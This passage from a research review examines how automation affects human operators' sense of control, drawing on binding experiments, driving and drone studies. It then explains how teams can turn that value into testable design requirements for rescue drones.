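| Average error in the estimated gap before it | -42 ms (binding) | +31 ms (not significantly different from zero) |
| Judgement after choosing the direction | not asked | mostly "I caused it" |
| Judgement after pressing the space bar | not asked | mostly "I didn't cause it" |

Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's response but not the final outcome, yet still judged that they had caused the outcome when their instruction was specific. Winning doesn't explain this judgement, since people who had pressed the space bar gave low ratings whether they won or lost points. But people who could choose nearly always steered towards the reward, so the experiment can't show how people judge their own instruction when it turns out badly.

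The judgements are more convincing than the time estimates. The experiment had no baseline without an instruction, so the 42 milliseconds measure estimation error, not binding as Kong, Vernet and Farnè define it. The correction for length may also have exaggerated the contrast. If Didion and colleagues fitted one regression to both gaps, the corrected errors would average roughly zero, so a negative error for one gap would make the other positive. They also never asked for an estimate of the whole span from key press to movement, which is the gap between an operator's own action and the outcome.

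The study still suggests that when a drone operator orders the drone back to its line, she may feel that she caused the immediate spoken reply, "returning to line", without feeling that she caused the turn itself. She is more likely to conclude that she caused the turn if she chose where the drone went than if she pressed a general "resolve" button and let the software choose. A team that measures only her reaction to the spoken reply could therefore give a good score to a console that leaves her feeling detached from the drone's flight.

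Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility, even if this adds some "friction". That seems sensible before an operator sends a crew up a hillside, but not before an emergency halt. They also caution that they can't show the results apply to real command systems. The longest gap they tested was 700 milliseconds, and a rescue drone's response may take many times that.

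### Does binding measure agency?

The traditional view is that binding occurs because people intended the action. The rival view is that people perceive any two events they take to be cause and effect as closer together in time, and that an intended action and its effect are only one example. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) calls this "causal binding" and reports a virtual-reality study led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recorded hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. Their time estimates were about as short for the recorded hand as for their own.

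Wiesing and Zimmermann provide the best evidence for the traditional view. They ran three versions of that study, with 26 people in each, and every time the average estimate of the delay was shorter when people pressed the button themselves. In the version closest to the original, the averages were 378 milliseconds for their own press, 410 for the recorded hand and 411 for the button alone. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that estimates in the original study drifted towards the average delay and hid the effect, but their data didn't confirm this. They now suspect that the original study's hand tracking hid it.

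The best evidence against binding as a measure of agency comes from Gutzeit and colleagues. They first compared people who pressed a key with people who only watched, and found the usual binding of about 70 milliseconds. Then they had 40 people press a key in two conditions. In one, the key turned a white symbol yellow. In the other, the symbol was already changing colour at random, and the key press triggered one last change that looked like the others. People felt 79 percent responsible for the yellow symbol and 26 percent responsible for the flickering one. Yet they underestimated the delay by 131 milliseconds with the yellow symbol and 143 with the flickering one, so their time estimates barely changed even though their sense of agency differed greatly. This result is also a problem for the causal theory, because people mostly didn't believe they had caused the flickering symbol's last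 change.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, varied whether participants intended to press the key. In some trials, an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down onto the key after a cue that made the timing predictable. In their 2023 preprint, 43 people estimated the delay before a light bulb came on. Their estimates were 245 milliseconds after their own press, 238 after a forced press and 274 when they only watched. When a tone replaced the bulb, the evidence for a difference between free and forced presses was inconclusive.

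These results conflict less than they seem to. Wiesing and Zimmermann compared people who moved with people who sat still. In the crucial comparisons by Gutzeit and by Kong, everyone felt their own finger go down. Binding may depend mainly on a person's finger moving at a moment they can anticipate. Nobody has proved this, and the result with the recorded hand doesn't fit it. But if it is right, a dummy halt button would produce as much binding as a real one.

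The latest results give little reason to trust binding more. In a virtual-reality study from June 2026, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, estimates were shorter for passive actions than for active ones at the two longer delays, the opposite of the traditional prediction. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, from March 2026, found that binding went with reported agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. In binding's favor, *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect* (2025) linked it to brain rhythms that accompany movement, and an earlier experiment with simulated aircraft found less binding as automation increased. However, the brain study ties binding more to movement than to control over an outcome. For now, a team should base its verdict on ratings and treat binding as optional.

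### A protocol for testing a console

The following plan compares an old console with a new one in a simulator. Its trial numbers follow those of Gutzeit and colleagues, and the rest is a proposal that each team should pilot.

1. **Prepare short episodes** of about 30 seconds, each of which calls for a command such as "return to line". Use equally difficult episodes for both consoles, with the same share of happy endings, so that success doesn't pass for control. Every operator uses both consoles, and half start with the new one.
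2. **Let operators practise** until they stop improving. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) notes that better performance tends to go with higher reported agency, so an unfamiliar console could score badly just because it is unfamiliar.
3. **Run 72 episodes per console**, in two blocks of 36. After a random 12 of them, once the operator has seen the result, ask how much she caused it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking every time would keep her thinking about control.
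4. **Give the six statements** after each block, before telling her how well she did.
5. **Add a block without control**, in which the drone makes the same turns but ignores her commands, and explain this afterwards. If she still reports a lot of control, her ratings can't distinguish the console from a dummy.
6. **Log what each command changed**, and set it beside the rating, to find the moments when she felt in control without being so.
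7. **Compare each operator with herself**: her average on the new console minus her average on the old one. Gutzeit and colleagues calculated that they needed about 33 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. A team with eight operators will reliably detect only a large one.

If the team also wants to measure binding, it should do so in a separate session, using only the console's confirmation beep and delays under a second. About 60 estimates per condition would match the number Kong and colleagues used. The team should measure a separate baseline for each console, ideally by having someone else press the operator's finger down at a predictable moment. It should then compare the two binding scores, never the raw estimates.

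## How much to automate without losing the sense of control

If a rescue team can measure its operators' sense of control, it can use the results to decide how much work to give the drone. The drone can take over a whole step, such as labelling shapes, or help with a movement, such as by steadying the operator's joystick commands in a gust of wind. People's sense of control seems to fall as soon as a machine takes over a step, but they can accept a lot of help with a movement before they feel less in control.

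The best-known scale of automation, from the engineers' association SAE International, defines what the driver has to do at each level, but it doesn't predict how much in control she will feel. As *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* explains, a Level 0 car leaves all the driving to the driver. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car with both, while the driver does everything else. A Level 3 car does all the driving but may signal the driver to take over. A Level 4 car can manage even if she doesn't respond, and a Level 5 car can drive itself wherever a human could drive. Two Level 2 cars can still give her quite different feelings of control, depending on how they combine her steering with their own.

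### When the machine takes over a whole step

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) automated the steps of a task one at a time. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned route. When another aircraft got in the way, software circled it in red. The participant or the software then had to choose, set and engage a new heading. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged, and 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later a message showed whether it had worked.

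| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision | Software | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision and setting | Software | Software | Operator |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software |

Participants worked through nine conflicts at each level. After each conflict they estimated the delay between engagement and message, and after each set of nine they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. Their ratings fell and their delay estimates grew longer each time the software took over another step. Longer estimates indicate less binding.

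In the fully automatic condition, participants had no button press to time from, so they timed the delay from the light and sound. The result for this level can't separate the effect of losing control from the effect of not making a movement. But participants pressed the same button at the other three levels, and both measures fell across these levels too, so the missing press can't explain the whole pattern. Participants who had just chosen and set a heading had also been busier, which alone could have changed how long the delay seemed. At the shortest delay, where most earlier studies suggest binding should be strongest, the level of automation made no significant difference to the time estimates.

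The ratings are easier to interpret but somewhat predictable, because participants who try four arrangements in a row know which one gave them least to do. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* warns that people who notice that conditions differ tend to rate them differently even if they feel equally in control. The middle levels of automation are more informative. When the software had chosen the heading, the participant could still have blocked the manoeuvre by not pressing the button, but she felt less strongly that she had caused it. A drone console that leaves its operator only an "approve" button would give her a veto but a weaker sense of control. Something similar may happen in creative work, since *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* cites studies in which people in an editor's role felt much less in control.

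Some choices seem to matter more than others to the sense of control. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Zanatto and colleagues (2023) that restricted people's choice of what to do, whether to do it, or when. Restricting the "what" or the "whether" lowered the sense of control, but restricting the timing had no significant effect. Chen and Zhang used similar categories in their own experiment, where 43 students rated their control over the inflation of a simulated balloon.

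| How the balloon started inflating | Average control rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The student pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer named, at any time | 4.58 |
| The student pressed a named key within two seconds of a prompt | 4.10 |
| The computer started it | 3.77 |

The two-second deadline lowered the rating by about half a point. The balloon started by itself if the student missed the deadline, so the student had also lost the choice of whether to start it. This may explain why the drop seems to contradict Zanatto's result on timing.

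More troubling, students felt about half a point more in control when they could choose a key, even though the choice made no difference to the balloon. A team should therefore check that the choices it leaves to operators can change the search.

### When the machine shares a movement

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments in which 60 people, 30 in each, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving white bar. In most trials, a computer altered the cursor's distance from the centre, usually to help. At 33 percent automation, a cursor that the joystick would have put 100 pixels off centre appeared 67 pixels off, and at 90 percent it appeared 10 pixels off. At 100 percent, it stayed on the centre whatever the person did. After each trial, participants rated their control and their performance from 1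 to 7.

| Automation | Sense of control, compared with no help | Rated performance, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

People's sense of control rose with a little automated help and fell below its starting level only once automation exceeded 90 percent. Ueda and colleagues explain this with the comparator model. People who had practised without help knew roughly where moving the joystick should put the cursor. They could credit themselves with small improvements, but at 95 percent automation the cursor was too accurate for them to believe they were steering it.

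Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the assistance, so the experiment may show how much help people can receive without noticing it rather than how much they will accept. At 90 percent automation, participants had far less actual control over the cursor than without help, but felt no significant loss of control. A drone operator needs to know what her machine is correcting, so a designer can't hide the assistance from her.

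Automated help can increase people's sense of control even when they know about it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a computer game that responded with a delay, in which a program ignored players' wrong key presses. Players felt more in control with the program than without it, and another research group later found the same when players knew about the program.

Berberian's and Ueda's results can both be right because their experiments automated different things. Berberian's participants lost a whole step each time, and they knew it. Ueda's participants kept moving the joystick while the computer helped them towards their goal. When nothing they did affected the cursor, their sense of control fell too, as it had for the people who only watched the aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of automation on the same task. The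 long plateau may also be unusual. *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations* reports an experiment in which people's sense of control over a cursor fell with every reduction in their share of control.

Studies of driving suggest that help works best when it does what the driver is already trying to do. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, had 19 young men drive a simulated car while another vehicle cut in and suddenly slowed down. In half of the 40 trials, the car began braking by itself after 100 milliseconds, whereas drivers in a pilot study had needed about 700 to reach the pedal. With this help, the drivers kept a steadier speed afterwards and rated their driving higher, but their sense of control was about the same. Again, the researchers hadn't told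 them about the assistance, and it lasted at most four seconds.

Assistance can reduce drivers' sense of control when they can feel it working against them. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a simulator study in which the car steered only when it was leaving the road, yet drivers still felt less in control than when they drove unaided. The review also describes a remotely operated construction machine. Its operators felt about as much in control as under manual operation when the software improved the path they were steering, but much less when it helped by moving the machine towards the goal.

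*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining a driver's steering with a car's. The 24 participants overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road while the computer held the speed constant. In one mode, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver applied enough force, then gave way completely until the driver had relaxed for more than a second. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

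With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger time margin before a collision. They also rated their control higher, although George and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The difference in reaction times may be exaggerated because reactions were measured differently in the two modes. With shared steering, any sufficient force against the automation counted as a reaction, and a hand already holding the wheel could produce that force before the driver had decided anything. The time margin doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that shared steering gave drivers more actual control.

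The same experiment shows why a team shouldn't judge safety from ratings of control. Drivers tended to report more control on drives where they reacted more slowly. George and colleagues suggest that late reactions require larger corrections, which may make people feel they are doing more.

### Reliability, feedback and the choice of task

A more reliable machine might make an operator feel more in control, because she can predict it, or less, because it requires less input from her. The evidence conflicts. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) analysed results from 34 people who had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by pressing an arrow key. Sometimes they chose the direction, and sometimes they had to accept the system's choice. On average, the system performed worse than they did, about as well, or better, and it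 displayed its confidence in half of the trials.

People underestimated the delay between their key press and a sound by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. This extra binding appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into the task when they saw they couldn't rely on the system. But when the system didn't display its confidence, people showed more binding for choices it had forced on them than for their own, the reverse of what we would expect from the aircraft experiment. The researchers deliberately didn't ask people to rate their control, and there are doubts about what binding measures, so these results may reflect effort more than control.

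Chen and Zhang did collect ratings in another of their balloon experiments, and found the opposite. The 51 students received a warning on 80, 50 or 20 percent of the balloons. Their average control ratings were 3.91, 3.72 and 3.46 out of 7, respectively, so they felt slightly more in control when the system was more reliable. Chen and Zhang suggest that missed warnings and false alarms affect people differently. A simpler explanation is that people rated their control in one experiment, while the other measured their perception of time. If so, a team has little reason to fear that better vision software will reduce operators' sense of control, although operators may stop checking very reliable software.

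Feedback can raise the sense of control even when it is irrelevant to the task. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked 24 people to press a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. They warned participants that the computer would often stop the circle automatically, which it did in 90 of every 105 trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed when the person pressed the key.

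| What happened | Average control rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| The computer stopped the circle, with no flash | 5.82 |
| The computer stopped it, and it flashed at the key press | 6.08 |
| The person stopped it | 6.80 |

When the circle flashed at random moments instead, ratings fell from 5.91 without a flash to 5.54, so the flash helped only when it followed the person's action. In a second experiment, a separate square that appeared above the circle when the person pressed the key had no significant effect.

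The flash made a small difference. More surprisingly, even without the flash, people rated their control at nearly 6 out of 10 for stops they hadn't caused, though they knew the computer made most of the stops. Nakashima and Kumada warn that such an illusion could lead to accidents, so a drone's icon should flash only when a command has reached the drone.

In a third experiment, where participants always stopped the circle themselves, the flash made no difference, but delay did. Without a flash, their average rating was 6.44 when the brake took effect after 100 milliseconds, 5.55 after 300 and 4.11 after 500. A faster radio link would probably do more than a livelier display to help operators feel in control.

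People also feel more in control of an autonomous machine if they decide how it behaves. Yang and colleagues described four household robots to survey participants. Their statistical model predicts a control rating of 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user steers remotely, 2.5 for one that the user teaches by demonstration, 1.5 for one that runs the manufacturer's program, and about 1.4 for one that a hired professional steers. They conclude that a third party's involvement lowers the sense of control more than autonomy does. However, they also told participants that the user could take over the robot taught by demonstration with a controller. They did not mention this option for the robot that runs the manufacturer's program, so the override may explain part of the difference between the two ratings.

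People's preferences depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly favoured the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose the robot they would steer themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Participants rated their sense of control only once for each robot, not for each task, so the survey shows that people want more control when a task is risky but doesn't show whether they feel less of it.

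### Automation and risk-taking

A weaker sense of control may also change how operators behave. Chen and Zhang tested this with a gambling game in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little money, but the player loses that balloon's money if it bursts, so pumping more means taking more risk. In the first experiment, 55 students either pumped by hand or let the computer pump every 0.3 seconds until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer.

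This extra caution probably cost the students money. If the bursting points were spread evenly over the range Chen and Zhang used, from the 2nd pump to the 45th, a player would earn the most by stopping after about 22 pumps. But students may have stopped the computer early to allow for their own reaction time, which they didn't need to do when pumping by hand.

The experiment with four ways of starting the balloon avoids this problem, because the computer did the pumping in every condition. Students averaged 20.5 pumps when the computer started the balloon, 21.2 when they had to press a named key before a deadline, and 21.7 when they could press it at any time. Chen and Zhang used mediation analysis to test whether the sense of control accounted for the effect of automation on pumping.

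A mediation analysis splits the effect of automation on pumps into two parts. The indirect part, which runs through the sense of control, is the change in control ratings per step of automation multiplied by the change in pumps per point of control at a given level of automation. The direct part is the effect of automation on pumps when control ratings are equal. Ratings fell by about 0.45 points per step, and the indirect effect was -0.44 pumps, which implies that each extra point of control went with roughly one more pump. The direct effect was not significantly different from zero, so Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of control fully mediated the effect of automation.

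In the experiment with warnings, a step up in reliability raised the number of pumps by 0.55 through the sense of control and by 2.14 directly. The sense of control therefore partially mediated the effect, accounting for about a fifth of it. The rest could come simply from the warnings being useful.

The analysis can't show that feeling in control made students take risks. Students rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew the result, so a long, profitable run could have made them feel more in control. The analysis also pooled all students' balloons, so students who both gave high ratings and pumped a lot could have produced much of the link between control and pumping. Students felt most in control when they could press any key at any time, but Chen and Zhang found no significant difference in pumping between this condition and the others. Damen (2019), an earlier balloon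 experiment that they cite, provides better evidence of a causal effect, because people took more risks when feedback was immediate than when it was delayed.

An operator who feels little control over a drone might call it back too early and leave ground unsearched. She might instead take more risks. Chen and Zhang cite driving studies in which automation led to more dangerous behaviour. A team should watch for both responses in its own simulator.

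### Choosing which steps to leave to the operator

These experiments can guide the division of work between a drone and its operator, but they can't supply exact limits. Most participants were students or young adults at research institutions, and their tasks lasted seconds or minutes, with little at stake. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary for this reason. Experienced pilots might notice a machine's help sooner than students do, or they might be so used to it that it doesn't bother them.

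The tasks also mostly involved moving something and seeing the result. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* criticises research on the sense of control for concentrating on bodily acts and their outcomes, but a drone operator spends much of her time watching and deciding. Nakashima and Kumada say their flash would not help someone who only supervises. Ueda and colleagues doubt that their 90 percent limit applies elsewhere, and expect people to tolerate more automation in a slow-responding machine such as a tanker. Their percentage measures how much of a cursor's error the computer removed, so it doesn't mean a drone can safely do 90 percent of a rescue.

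The evidence is good enough to suggest which designs to try first. A team could proceed as follows:

1. List every step from noticing something to acting on it, and separate single decisions from continuous movements.
2. Give the drone the steps that the operator can't do in time or does clearly worse. Her sense of control is no reason to let her fly into a tree.
3. Where a movement remains for her to make, let the drone improve the path she is steering instead of pursuing a goal of its own, and tell her that it does this.
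4. Where a decision remains, let her choose *what* the drone does. If she only presses the button that starts it, she has a veto but will probably feel less involved.
5. If the drone has to decide because there is no time to ask, let her set its rules beforehand and show her what it is about to do. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite an experiment in which announcing a system's next action improved both people's sense of control and their performance.
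6. Build two or three versions and test them with working operators, including some failures that the drone doesn't announce. Choose the most automated version in which operators catch the failures in time and their control ratings hold up. If no version achieves both, catching the failures matters more.

For the search on the snowy hillside, this might lead to the following division.

| Step | Who does it | Reason |
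|---|---|---|
| Fly the search lines and avoid trees | Drone | It needs constant attention and fast reactions |
| Pick out shapes in the video | Drone, with the operator free to add her own | It can examine every frame, but it misses things she may notice |
| Decide whether to leave the line for a shape | Operator | She can tell a log from a person, and a short wait costs little |
| Plan the route to the shape | Drone | Her knowledge adds little here |
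| Move in for a closer look | Both | She steers, and the drone steadies the flight |
| Send the rescue crew | Operator | A mistake puts people at risk |

The drawback of this division is that the operator must answer a question about every shape. If the software picks out forty shapes an hour, the operator may start approving them without looking, which is the automation bias that the questions are meant to prevent. The team could limit the questions to shapes that are more likely to be people, but the drone would then sometimes fly past a person without alerting the operator.

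## Turning the value into written requirements

Suppose the rescue team has decided that the operator chooses when the drone leaves its search line to look at a shape in the snow. The programmers still need to know how long the drone waits for her answer, what it does in the meantime and how quickly it has to obey. If nobody writes this down, each programmer will settle it alone, and testers will have nothing to check the result against. A team can get from "our operators value a sense of control" to something testable in five steps:

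1. Ask operators when they want control and what they fear losing.
2. State what control means in this particular system.
3. Derive requirements from that meaning.
4. Score the design options against control and against the values that compete with it, such as speed and safety.
5. Trace each requirement back to the value behind it and forward to the part of the design that meets it.

Teams should expect to go round more than once, because scoring can expose a definition that was too vague.

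### Asking operators about control

Operators tend to answer general questions in general terms. The pilots in DroneResponse's survey wanted to be able to switch off the automatic controls "when needed", but a programmer can't tell from that when the switch is needed or how fast it has to work. People can be more specific once they have tried something.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) describes a study at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission. In the mission, they worked alongside unarmed, dog-shaped robots after an explosion had hit a residential building. Several soldiers said control was important to them but shouldn't increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control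 when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers turned these comments into two requirements for the next version, one to limit communication load and one to keep soldiers aware of each robot's location and activities.

A week later, the soldiers came back for a values workshop, where they went through the scenario again and named what mattered to them. The researchers arranged the answers in a map with three layers. The mission layer included safety, peace and privacy, the robot layer included accuracy and reliability, and the layer for working with the robot included trust, training and responsibility. The soldiers also discussed conflicts between these values, and one soldier would always put care before speed.

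Eight people reacting to an imagined future robot can't establish what soldiers in general want, and neither requirement included a number. Still, the comment about workload is valuable because a designer who equates control with approvals would have given these soldiers more work, which they didn't want.

Agrawal and colleagues offer 17 interview questions about drones that act under supervision. Several are directly about control. They cover when a person should step in and what triggers it, whether the drone should obey a command regardless of what it knows about its surroundings, and when and how the operator would still override the drone after hearing its explanation.

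Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate the questions on a drone that is tracking a victim when its battery runs low. By default, it requests a replacement from the other drones and then flies home. The answers show that the drones need each other's locations and that a replacement needs permission to track. The rescuers can also pick a different drone, which must then take over the tracking. In the resulting sequence of events, their choice also suspends the first drone's search for a replacement. A team could easily forget that detail and end up with two drones over one victim. Agrawal and colleagues had not yet tried the questions in a live session. For a second example, about a burning building, they answered the questions themselves, using what firefighters had told them in earlier brainstorming sessions.

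Asking open questions before showing anyone a list of values is safer. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of values that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Others, who had no list but visited the shop and talked to customers, chose helpfulness as the most important value. The visit may have made as much difference as the list, but a team that puts "sense of control" on its questionnaire will find it hard to tell who would have mentioned it anyway.

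The team shouldn't accept every answer as it stands either. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out that something can be important to people without being morally valuable, so designers should ask what reasons there are to pursue it. He also wants them to consider people who never use a technology but are affected by it. On the hillside, this includes the missing walker, to whom it doesn't matter whether the pilot enjoys flying by hand.

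### From the value to a requirement

Van de Poel separates defining a value from specifying what it requires in a particular context. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's data, the app needs settings that let users decide who sees what. If it means that data should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to build those norms into the app.

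"Control" is ambiguous. One drone pilot may take it to mean being able to stop the drone, another being able to correct its labels, and a third just knowing what it is doing. Each meaning calls for different engineering, and a team that doesn't choose between them may build a good stop button for pilots who wanted to correct labels.

Van de Poel recommends a hierarchy with three levels: values, norms and design requirements. A norm says what respecting the value means in a given context, and a requirement makes the norm specific enough to build. For the drone, part of the hierarchy might look like this:

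| Value | Norm | What the requirement has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | The operator can stop any drone | How fast, and what the drone does next |
| Sense of control | The operator can undo a false sighting | Which drones and people must hear of it, and how soon |
| Sense of control | The operator knows what each drone is doing | Which changes the console shows, and how soon |

A team can also read the hierarchy upwards, starting from an existing feature and asking what it is for. If nobody can name a norm that a flashing icon serves, for example, the icon may be only decorative.

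Each step from value to norm to requirement takes judgement. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European smart-farming project, gives a small hierarchy for user autonomy. One of its norms is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one of its requirements is to always show the available options. The guide describes this process as translation rather than deduction. "The operator can stop any drone" doesn't imply a limit of two seconds rather than four, so somebody has to choose the number and give a reason.

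### Three methods compared

The hierarchy belongs to value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the 1980s in research on how people use computers. It combines analysis of what a value means, research with the people affected, and study of the technology. Teams can decide when to use its many tools.

*Value-based requirements engineering* (Thew and Sutcliffe, 2017) describes a lighter method for analysts who have little time with the people they interview. The analyst lists hunches about what matters to the interviewees and matches each one to tables of values, motivations and emotions. The analyst revises the list after each interview, then uses the tables' suggestions to write requirements. The analyst also treats emotions as warnings. If a pilot becomes anxious or irritated while discussing a new feature, the feature may threaten something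 she values but hasn't mentioned.

Sutcliffe has already used the method to turn a wish for control into a working feature of SAMS, software that monitors older people's computer use for early signs of dementia. He held workshops with 24 people and interviewed 13. Most workshop participants insisted on controlling their own data, and interviewees said they wanted to feel in control by managing their own health. The project responded by requiring a control that stops the recording and a display where people could see summaries of their recorded activity.

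Hunches can also be wrong. An analyst who tried the method in industry expected scientists to guard their research data. The hunch prompted him to ask, and he found that most of those he interviewed were happy to share details of their work. Thew and Sutcliffe didn't compare projects with and without the method, so their cases show that analysts can use it but don't establish whether it produces better requirements.

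IEEE 7000 is much more formal. The engineers' association approved this standard in June 2021, and the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), followed the next year. Its use is voluntary. As Spiekermann and Winkler explain, a team begins with three questions, which come from three schools of moral philosophy:

- What good and harm would follow if people used the system on a large scale?
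- How would it affect the character of the people involved in the long run?
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they want society to keep?

The question about character is unusual. It suits supervised machines well because a pilot who only watches for five years may lose the skill to take over.

The organisation then ranks the important values and breaks each into more concrete qualities. Each quality leads to an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a testable threshold. Next, engineers ask what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and design a countermeasure. If the requirement is that the operator can halt the drone, one threat is a lost radio link, and a countermeasure might be to make the drone hover automatically when that happens. A document called the Value Register connects the values, qualities, requirements, threats and countermeasures in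 a numbered chain.

| | Value sensitive design | Thew and Sutcliffe | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | People who use the system or feel its effects | The analyst's hunches | Three ethical questions |
| Reaches requirements through | Norms | Tables of values, motivations and emotions | Value qualities and thresholds |
| Handles conflicts by | Several strategies, which the team chooses | Negotiation, at the analyst's discretion | Ranking the values |
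| Leaves behind | A hierarchy, if the team draws one | An annotated list of hunches | A numbered register |

*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, June 2026) argues that value sensitive design is good at eliciting values but has no concrete way to turn them into properties of a system. It also finds that the method gives little help after release. Spiekermann and Winkler also say it lacks a strict process. The criticism goes a little too far, because Van de Poel's hierarchy ends in design requirements, and he includes monitoring after release among the steps. But the hierarchy doesn't require anyone to specify a number, which IEEE 7000 at least pushes people to do.

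Such rigour is demanding. Spiekermann and Winkler quote the technical head of a UNICEF platform, who expected the method to change 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member, so their enthusiasm warrants some caution. A small rescue team could probably do well with a hierarchy, a list of hunches for its interviews, and the register's system of numbering everything. The full standard makes more sense for a manufacturer that has to show customers how it reached its decisions.

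### How DroneResponse scored its options

Marczak-Czajka and colleagues, the DroneResponse researchers, published their scoring. They rated each design option as strongly helping (++), weakly helping (+), weakly hurting (−) or strongly hurting (−−) each of the 11 values from their survey.

One decision concerned bad weather. US rules require visibility of at least three statute miles, about 4.8 kilometres, from the control station. DroneResponse checks the weather before take-off, and the researchers compared two ways of handling a failed check.

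| Option | Safety | Transparency | Sense of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can override the limit by logging an exception | − | + | ++ |
| The drone won't take off below the limit | ++ | | −− |

Which option scores highest depends on how much weight each value gets, which the table doesn't specify. If ++ counts as 2, − as −1 and a blank as 0, the override gets 2 points and the ban gets 0. But if the team counts safety double, the override gets 1 and the ban gets 2. The visibility limit is also a legal one, and a log entry doesn't by itself make a flight lawful. Marczak-Czajka and colleagues write that a system must fully address laws and regulations, so a team should first remove the options it can't legally use and score only the rest.

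Another decision was where to run the software that detects people. Running it on board lets the drone react to a sighting at once and decide for itself when to track someone, but the computing drains the battery and produces heat. If the software runs on the ground, the drone streams its video down and changes its behaviour only when the operator commands it. The researchers thought this could increase trust, because a person would make every judgement about the images, but the drone would respond more slowly. They also considered an alert that lets the operator override the drone's decision about a possible victim. They put the key parts of the software on board and ran heavier programs on the ground, which gave more accurate results and let operators give feedback.

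The biggest decision for the sense of control was between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Under the human-in-the-loop option, the drone would have made only simple decisions by itself, such as returning home on a low battery. The researchers chose human-on-the-loop because it is more efficient and makes it practical to fly several drones at once. They accepted that it could weaken the operator's sense of control and added two features to compensate. First, the system generates an explanation for every autonomous action, which the operator can display on request. Generating these explanations makes the system somewhat less efficient. Second, she can take control at any time with a command that makes the drone halt and hover.

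These features make up for different losses. The halt command gives the operator actual control over where the drone is, while an explanation gives her knowledge but helps only if she asks for it in time. Neither corrects the label on the log. The halt command may do little for the *feeling* of control, since being able to block a manoeuvre didn't make up for losing the choice of heading in Berberian's aircraft experiment.

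All of these scores are the researchers' judgements. No operator tried the options, and nobody measured whether halt-and-hover makes pilots feel more in control. The table is still useful because a team using it has to acknowledge that an efficient design may have drawbacks for the operator. It would be more convincing if operators and designers scored the options separately and wrote down their reasons. Where they disagreed, the team could build both versions and collect ratings in a simulator.

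Scoring only reveals conflicts. Van de Poel describes four strategies for resolving them. A team can put the values on one scale and look for the best total, which requires weights like those in the weather example. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. It can reinterpret what a value requires, since another interpretation may not cause the conflict. Or it can invent a design that avoids the conflict, and DroneResponse's split between on-board and ground software is a modest example. For control over a rescue drone, minimums are probably the safest choice, because no gain in search speed should compensate for a halt command that fails.

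### A score for conflicts between people

People can also want different things from the same requirement. In *HM-Req*, Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser (2026) propose a way to find these disagreements early. Their framework covers requirements for monitoring people, such as tracking a worker's position near robots. Each person affected by a requirement picks the value that matters most to them from Schwartz's list of 56 and briefly explains why. Software then calculates how far apart the chosen values are.

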